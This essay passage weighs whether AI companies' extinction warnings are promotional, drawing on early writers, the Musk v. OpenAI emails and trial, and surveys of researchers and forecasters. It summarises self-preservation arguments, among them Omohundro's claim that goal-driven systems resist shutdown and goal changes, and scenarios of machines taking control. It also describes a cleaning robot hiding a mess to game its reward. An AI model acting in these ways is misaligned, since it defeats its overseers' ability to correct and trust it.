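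Judge doubts that a slowdown would hurt the laboratories. They spend vast sums on training new models and must soon persuade creditors that they can control this spending. Cutting it because further improvements might not be profitable would look like failure, whereas cutting it for the sake of humanity looks responsible. He finds it revealing that Altman and Musk immediately supported Amodei's September 2026 call to moderate progress at the frontier, after their companies had long rejected demands for a pause. He thinks a laboratory is best placed when its models are good enough to automate office work and dangerous enough that spending more on better ones seems reckless.

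If he is right, the model should include two kinds of slowdown. Suppose the warning raises the total chance of a slowdown by fifteen points, as in the losing case above. Nine of those points are for a slowdown that governments impose, which costs the laboratory 400. The other six are for one that the laboratories negotiate on their own terms, which saves them money and adds 100. The expected change is 50 − 36 + 6, a gain of 20 instead of a loss of 10. The chip supplier loses either way, because the laboratories save money by buying fewer of its chips.

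This is the most convincing explanation of why a cynical company would choose extinction over a safer subject. But it works only if the laboratories can control what happens after they frighten people, and if investors accept slower development from companies whose valuations depend on rapid growth. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) calls the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" for lawyers to describe in offering documents. Share prices and investors' own statements are better evidence of the sizes involved than these invented figures.

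### Motive and truth

Not all of the critics accuse the speakers of dishonesty. Sacks comes close by alleging a hidden goal, although a company could hide a commercial aim and still believe in the danger. Gebru, as Swoboda and colleagues paraphrase her, sees the extinction story as a diversion tactic, which also implies intent, and Marcus suspects marketing in the talk of a slowdown. The other critics' arguments, including Vinsel's and Seymour's, do not depend on dishonesty. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and Judge writes that they need not be insincere to serve the companies' financial interests. Barkett says that the contradictions he found in Amodei's essay are not evidence of bad faith.

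Andreessen's position is less consistent. He first treated the Baptists as true believers. Then, in Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he complained that they offer no testable hypothesis and called their position so extreme that he would "question their motives as well". An investor's reply, Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, objected that he was psychoanalysing people who raise concerns instead of answering them. It said that his only response to the danger itself was to assert that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive.

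The objection is that Andreessen commits the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A valid mathematical proof would still be valid if a tobacco company published it. Similarly, the strength of an argument that AI could escape human control depends on its premises, regardless of whether its author owns shares in Anthropic.

But most people cannot check the premises. They have not seen the unreleased models and could not evaluate them if they had, so they have to rely on testimony, and the motive of whoever gives it matters. Suppose a company would warn the public with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, and a listener who began with a 5% estimate of the danger should raise it to about 14%. Now suppose that warnings are profitable, and that half of the companies that would otherwise have kept quiet issue warnings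 for the profit. The probabilities of a warning become 0.95 and 0.65, the ratio drops to 1.46, and the listener's estimate should rise only to about 7%.

The estimate in this example never falls below the original 5%, however strong the temptation becomes. Proof that a company profits from a warning is a reason to ignore the warning and look for evidence elsewhere, but not to think the world is safer than before. The same applies to reassurance. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that strict regulation could ruin, so his confidence that AI will save the world deserves as much suspicion as Amodei's fear that it might not.

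## Documents from before the companies had products to sell

OpenAI released its first commercial product in 2020, and Anthropic was founded in 2021, so earlier warnings of extinction were not advertisements for ChatGPT or Claude. David Krueger, an AI researcher who has been in the field for longer than either company has existed, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. He allowed, in the same testimony on openparliament.ca, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

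Krueger is right about the dates, but an old text can still be poor evidence. Its author may have feared something much milder than extinction, or may have had something else to sell.

### From machines in control to human extinction

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* in 1951 for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", an allusion to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. He did not predict that they would kill people. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing, notes that he had in mind intellectuals who feared for their jobs. *Mocking AI Panic*, which takes Turing more literally, quotes his opinion that such machines were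 "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if they arrived at all.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about machines that do exactly what people tell them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a fast machine may finish a task before anyone realises it is going wrong, so people should be quite sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. His example was a machine that learns strategy from war games and then wins a real war on points, at the cost of the nation's survival. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

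In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. That machine could then design a better one again, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was mainly an enthusiast at the time, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine soon. He had changed his mind by 1998, when he wrote in a private autobiographical note that "survival" should probably read "extinction".

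Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result.

None of these writers explained why a machine with no grudge against people would kill them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in California, did so in the 2000s. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end, and a year later he gave the example of a machine that converts the Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make them. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) argued that such a system would neither love nor hate people,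 but could find another use for the atoms in their bodies.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, generalized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Suppose a system's only goal is to win at chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, acquire more computers and stop anyone from changing its goal, because each of these would help it win more games. Omohundro concluded that almost any goal leads to these intermediate aims unless designers deliberately counteract them. He assumed that the system pursues its goal consistently, which Richard Seymour disputes for language models. But Omohundro published the argument a decade before there were language models worth investing in, so he can't have devised it to make them look impressive.

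Bostrom brought these ideas together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources, and that the first superintelligence might become too powerful for anyone to correct. He considered existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes a 2014 article in which the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last".

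In January 2015, many more researchers signed a far milder open letter on research priorities, organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for research to make AI robust and beneficial and to avoid "potential pitfalls", but did not mention extinction. A signature shows that someone wanted more safety research, but not that they believed AI might cause extinction.

| Text | How close it comes to extinction | What the author stood to gain |
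|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Machines take control | No evident financial interest |
| Wiener, 1960 | A machine sacrifices a nation | Attention for his popular books |
| Good, 1965 | Control is a condition of a good outcome | Support for research he wanted done |
| Vinge, 1993 | Extinction is one possibility | Readers for his science fiction |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | An academic career in a new subject |
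| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Extinction | Donations to the institute that employed him |
| Omohundro, 2008 | Systems that harm people while pursuing other goals | Interest in his own AI start-up |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Existential catastrophe as a plausible default | Royalties and donations to his institute |
| Open letter, 2015 | "Pitfalls" | Research grants, for some signatories |

The warnings grew more explicit over time, and the people giving them had more and more to gain from being believed. By 2008 a person could earn a living by warning about superintelligence. But simple opportunism is unlikely in Yudkowsky's case, because he co-founded his organisation, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner. He turned to warning about it after concluding that his original plan was dangerous.

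### The founders' early statements

In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. Asked how likely humans were to die out soon after AI reached their level, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. DeepMind, which he had co-founded the year before, had no product, but it did have investors. One of them, Peter Thiel, also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, so Legg's answer was unlikely to put him off, though it might have alarmed an ordinary shareholder.

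Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in a second post he asked governments to regulate it. OpenAI was founded that December. When he wrote the posts, Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI laboratory to promote, though he proposed one to Elon Musk within three months. At a conference that June, he combined the warning with a pitch for the industry, saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

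Dario Amodei's early work gives little support to the claim that he has always feared extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote at Google five years before he had a company of his own, shows an interest in safety but no fear of extinction. It deals with accidents that follow from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It mentions more extreme scenarios only to say that a productive discussion doesn't need them. Amodei may have held back his worst fears so that other engineers would take the subject seriously, or he may have been less afraid then than he is now.

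### Public and private words in Musk v. OpenAI

If the founders were pretending to fear AI, their private messages should sound less worried than their public ones. Outsiders can rarely check this, but Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit mission, and the case made hundreds of private documents public.

Musk described the danger of AI in private much as he did in public. *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence* (Clancy, 2017) reports that he once called AI the "biggest existential threat" to humankind. In a November 2015 email to Altman, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, 2026). A few months later he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that OpenAI's goal was safe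 AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

Altman's emails are consistent with his blog posts. The Decoder reports that in the exchange that led to OpenAI, he wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In June 2015 he wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". In October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

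Altman's private emails to Musk weren't necessarily candid. He was asking Musk for money, and Musk had been telling audiences since 2014 that AI was an existential threat. Anyone pitching to him would have put safety near the top. So the emails are only a little better than Altman's blog posts as evidence of what he believed.

An exchange from January 2016 is more revealing because nobody in it was raising money. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly was no cure for the safety problem and might "increase the risk to the world". As a competitor, he had his own reasons to discourage OpenAI from giving technology away. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its leading scientist, also set out the danger in an email to his colleagues, which Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces from the court record.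 He was writing about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself very fast. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind first. He concluded, and Musk agreed ("Yup"), that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes".

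The founders were more worried in private than in public, advertising openness while agreeing among themselves that it would become too dangerous. The same email also shows them choosing a public message for its effect on recruits. OpenAI made the concern public in its April 2018 charter, which said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published. A year later, the company initially withheld the full version of its model GPT-2.

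In June 2015, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that they hold back a letter on regulation until their new lab was under way, then publish it with a note saying that the project had made Altman think about what constraints the world needed, according to The Decoder. He offered to leave Musk's name off, and Musk agreed to everything. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". In the same conversation, Ilya Sutskever suggested that the company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". Notes from the conversation appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post the company wrote to discredit Musk's case. OpenAI chose which pages to print, but it had little reason to choose them for Sutskever's remark, which doesn't support its argument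 about who wanted to make a profit.

On the other hand, the founders did not appeal to fear of extinction in their drafts of OpenAI's launch announcement, where such an appeal would be most likely if the warnings were promotional. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and the drafts they exchanged promised benefits to humanity and freedom from financial obligations. This suggests they did not think fear of extinction was a good way to recruit.

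### Fear of extinction and fear of Google

Much of the private alarm was about who would control AI. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told him in 2017 that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted could make him the dictator. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* collects many such messages, including one from 2018 in which Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down. It also quotes the line "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad" from undated notes that it attributes to Altman.

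These messages are evidence that the founders believed AI would become enormously powerful, but not that they feared extinction, since a dictatorship would leave most people alive. The founders were writing to each other at a time when they had nothing to sell, which counts against the suspicion that they invented AI's power for investors. Their belief was also convenient, because someone who thinks a rival will either kill or rule everybody has an excellent reason to build the technology himself and keep control of it.

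Musk fell short of the rule he had set for himself in 2015. He put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). In August 2017, during the fight over control, he agreed to hold back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million. In September he said he would stop funding the lab unless his co-founders committed to staying, because otherwise he was paying for their start-up. In his journal that November, Brockman considered why Musk wouldn't risk his own fortune and concluded that Musk wasn't going to give up on Mars. "If he really thinks" that AGI will come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

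At Musk's urging, OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch. He had argued that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The non-profit received much less than it had announced. By OpenAI's own account, which Fortune (2024) reported, Musk gave under $45 million and everyone else together gave over $90 million. The founders inflated this number to impress outsiders, but it was a claim about their funding rather than about the danger of AI.

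### What the 2026 trial added

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk presented himself as an advocate of safety, while OpenAI replied that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Musk testified that Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to digital beings (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). The story gives Musk a high-minded reason for starting a rival to Google, but in testimony before the trial he said the friendship actually ended because he recruited Sutskever from Google.

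Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children. Musk's lawyers responded with testimony from former colleagues about Altman's honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground. By then both men were defending their reputations and fortunes, so their testimony is weaker evidence than the emails they wrote ten years earlier.

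The jury heard very little about extinction. Musk's side wanted Stuart Russell to testify about it as an expert, and OpenAI objected. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said, "We all could die," according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred discussion of a catastrophic or extinction event because the case was about a charitable trust. When Molo called it ironic that a company claiming to care about safety wanted to keep the risk from the jury, she replied that it was also ironic that his client was developing the same technology. The argument reveals little about what either side believes, because any defendant would object to a witness who told jurors that its product might kill them, and any plaintiff would want to call him.

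The verdict did not settle who had been sincere, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes the outcome as essentially a technicality. The lawyers had chosen their exhibits to prove or disprove a broken promise about a charity, so the documents give an incomplete picture of what the founders thought about extinction.

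### Technology money and the TESCREAL critique

Critics can accept these dates and still object that technology fortunes paid for much of the movement. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, supported Yudkowsky's institute and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, days after its open letter. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, joined OpenAI's board. He now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

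Funding from wealthy donors proves little by itself, since such donors also pay for research on AI's present harms. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations, for example, helped to launch the institute that Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. But Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz also put money into AI companies. They decided which frightened people got salaries, institutes and conferences, though they didn't create the fear, which Tallinn picked up from reading Yudkowsky. The concern is older than DeepMind and OpenAI partly because it helped to create them, as both companies raised early money from people who worried about superintelligence.

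Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The aims of these movements include enhancing human beings, merging them with machines, settling space and securing a vast future population. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they inspired the race to build AGI. On this account, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction share one ideology, because both expect a godlike machine and disagree only about whether humans can control it.

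The critique explains why people who fear AI keep founding AI companies, which the charge of lying cannot explain. It fits Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Yudkowsky, who came out of the extropian movement. It does not fit Wiener, whose warning about badly chosen purposes doesn't depend on a belief in utopia, and it does not refute Omohundro's argument, no matter who repeats it. Seven movements are also a lot to group under one label, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets.

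The critique most weakens the idea that each worried expert provides independent evidence. If a hundred researchers took their fear from *Superintelligence*, their agreement adds little to Bostrom's opinion. Even the early authors were not entirely independent, since Good had worked with Turing.

The dates rule out the claim that today's AI companies invented the fear of extinction, but the companies may still amplify it. Altman's email of June 2015, sent six months before OpenAI existed, shows that the founders were considering when to make a public call for AI regulation.

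## Surveys of researchers and the public

Early documents record the fears of a few prominent people, many of whom had read one another's work. Surveys also include researchers who have never founded a company or published a warning. If fear of extinction were mainly a sales message, it should be rare among people with nothing to sell, and even rarer before the products existed.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times with nearly the same questions. It contacts every author it can trace from leading AI publication venues, which were two conferences at first and have been six venues since 2023. One question asks respondents to imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".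 A more direct question, added in 2022, asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses this question with a lecture audience, reports that researchers' answers in the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports those of the next two surveys. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the numbers in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026).

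| Survey | Response | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Median estimate of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 people, 21% | 2061 | 5% ("extremely bad" result) |
| Summer 2022 | 738 people, 17% | 2060 | 5% (both questions) |
| October 2023 | 2,778 people, 15% | 2047 | 5% (both questions) |
| December 2024 | 2,052 people, 10%; 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 10% (direct question) |

The first row matters most to the argument about hype because the median researcher already gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction in 2016, years before OpenAI or Anthropic had products to sell. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups even earlier, in 2012 and 2013, for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, while people at conferences on general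 AI gave 24%. The conference attendees were there because the subject interested them, so the 8% is the better guide to the field.

Not every early survey found as much concern. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a similar question from another team, whose median answer was only 2%. But most of the growth in support for safety research came before OpenAI sold anything. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted the field to give it a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68% from a 2019 survey, and the latest AI Impacts survey found 72%. However, "safety" in these questions includes ordinary reliability, which researchers can want to improve without fearing human extinction.

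### The expected date moved more than the risk

Between surveys in summer 2022 and October 2023, the date by which researchers expected human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier, after shifting by only one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. In both years, the median respondent also gave I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

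This fits poorly with a simple version of the capability explanation, in which people see stronger systems and conclude that extinction has become more likely. It fits better with a version in which they conclude that the danger is more urgent. The direct question has no deadline, so someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives can move their forecast of its arrival thirteen years earlier and still answer 5%. That person now expects the danger within a working lifetime and has a stronger reason to speak up.

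The flat median counts equally against critics' suspicion that researchers repeat what AI companies tell them. In the months before the October 2023 survey, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and newspapers around the world reported it. If the statement had persuaded researchers, their estimates should have risen.

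Researchers may instead have absorbed the message that human-level AI is close. In both years, Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website, and those forecasts moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had based their forecast for human-level AI on progress in particular tasks, they probably would not have moved it thirteen years earlier. The shift looks more like a change of mood, which could have come from better chatbots or from the excitement around them.

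By December 2024 the pattern had reversed. The date had moved by only another five years, while the median answer to the direct question had doubled to 10%. Concern seems to have increased, but by much less than that doubling suggests. People answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 51 researchers out of a hundred say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two of them then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises only from 7.45% to 7.55%. In the actual survey, Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

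The December 2024 answers are also too old to settle the present dispute, because researchers gave them a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody who filled in the questionnaire could have been reacting to Coxon's resignation, though a critic may find it suspicious that AI Impacts published the results in the same month.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the direct question. One version asks about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, another asks about the same outcomes within a hundred years, and a third asks about them resulting from people's inability to control AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes and can't be more probable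 than all the ways combined. Respondents probably found the outcomes easier to imagine when the question gave a cause. The difference came from wording alone, and it is as large as the whole change in the median since 2016.

The forecast dates depend even more on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers gave 17 years. It asked others how probable human-level AI would be after 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put the 50% point at 34 years. The date was 2047 when the question was about machines doing all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. In the latest survey the two dates were 2042 and 2098. For this reason AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*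 advises quoting a range instead of a single median year, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

This problem affects comparisons over time less than it affects any single figure, because the wording has hardly changed. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Reporters also cause confusion when they mix surveys about different catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. This threshold is far below extinction, which helps explain why the result sounds far more alarming than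 anything AI Impacts has found. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* nevertheless reports the study straight after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI could kill all humans.

### The researchers who did not reply

Nine out of ten people whom AI Impacts invited to take a survey in December 2024 did not answer. After the 2023 survey, Scientific American published an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) explained that the results could exaggerate the risk because researchers who think it is negligible, and would have given lower answers, may not bother to open the survey.

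Grace has replied in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants so that it would not attract only enthusiasts. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part. But only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

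This last result is her best evidence, because people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote an answer to it. It still describes only people who replied. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of the whole field, not 51%, and the true median would be below 10%. If they were five times as likely to respond, their share would be about 17%. Non-response could therefore easily account for the recent rise in the median, but serious concern would be rare only if the imbalance were extreme.

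Other biases may push the dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect little progress in AI seldom make a career of it. But researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average in 2023. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher extinction estimates, so a more balanced sample might have shown slightly more worry.

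### Industry and academia

The best test of the promotional explanation would compare employees of frontier developers with academics who own no shares in them. If the academics were just as worried, money could not explain people's worry. If the employees were more worried, the result would be harder to interpret, because they have more to gain but also know more.

Only a crude version of this comparison exists. When Grace divided the 2023 respondents by workplace, people in industry and people in academia both had medians of at least 5%. That is decent evidence that researchers outside industry also take extinction seriously. But "industry" includes thousands of people who work for banks, car makers and small software firms, and some academics consult for AI companies or own their shares. None of the surveys discussed here gives separate extinction estimates for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic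 or Google DeepMind, or for people with equity in those companies. Portfolio adds that these staff are probably under-represented in the latest sample, because their employers now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find respondents.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff about explosive growth. This may be because the laboratory staff were influenced by their companies' publicity or because they had better evidence.

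A series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research contains much higher numbers. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI labs"), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, because people with something to say were more willing to take part and safety teams were overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

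### Top worries and a divided field

One large survey seems to contradict all of this. Its organisers call the results a "clear corrective to the media hype" in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs.

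The two surveys measure different things, since a researcher can put a 10% chance on human extinction at some unknown date and still worry most about next year's election. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns in much the same order. In the latest survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace also points out that the larger survey had a response rate of 4%. The 3% figure refutes the claim that AI researchers think of little except extinction, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction very unlikely, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

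Researchers also disagree more than the medians suggest. In 2022, 48% of AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result and a quarter gave zero, so the median of 5% did not reflect a consensus. In the latest survey, 26% gave at least a 25% chance of such a result, which is why the mean is so far above the median. But researchers don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

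In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tried to find out why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99% while Yann LeCun puts it near zero. He surveyed 111 AI experts about their views and their familiarity with the arguments. They fell roughly into two groups, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about goals and self-preservation. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

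Field sees a gap in education, and he may be right that some researchers dismiss an argument they have never encountered. But people who are already frightened have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who find the subject silly stop reading early. His survey cannot show whether reading changes people's views or their views determine how much they read. Cal Newport, who attributes the fear to ideology, could cite the same correlation as support. Grace's finding that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5% suggests that reading is not the whole explanation.

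### Forecasters with good records

Most AI researchers have never had their forecasting skill tested. The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions on politics and economics. In its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

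The superforecasters' estimates are some of the best survey evidence against a high risk of extinction. Superforecasters have no special stake in AI companies, and they earned their reputations through accurate forecasts. But those forecasts were on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. The superforecasters and the experts discussed the risk for months during the tournament, but their views moved little closer together.

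Superforecasters are calm about extinction even though they expect rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and the public, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A person can therefore expect rapid progress and still think extinction very unlikely, which is another reason not to treat a shorter timeline as a higher p(doom).

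Portfolio notes that the median expert on this panel expects considerably less progress than the leaders of the main AI laboratories do. This suggests that the experts aren't simply repeating what the companies say.

### What the public thinks

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

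The jump in concern followed both the release of ChatGPT and the first widely reported extinction warnings, so either could have caused it. Between 2023 and 2025, AI systems improved greatly and companies kept warning about them, but the share of worried Americans did not grow. Public concern seems to have risen once, when people first noticed the technology, rather than increasing with capability or the warnings. However, the survey question does not mention extinction, so someone worried about losing a job would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

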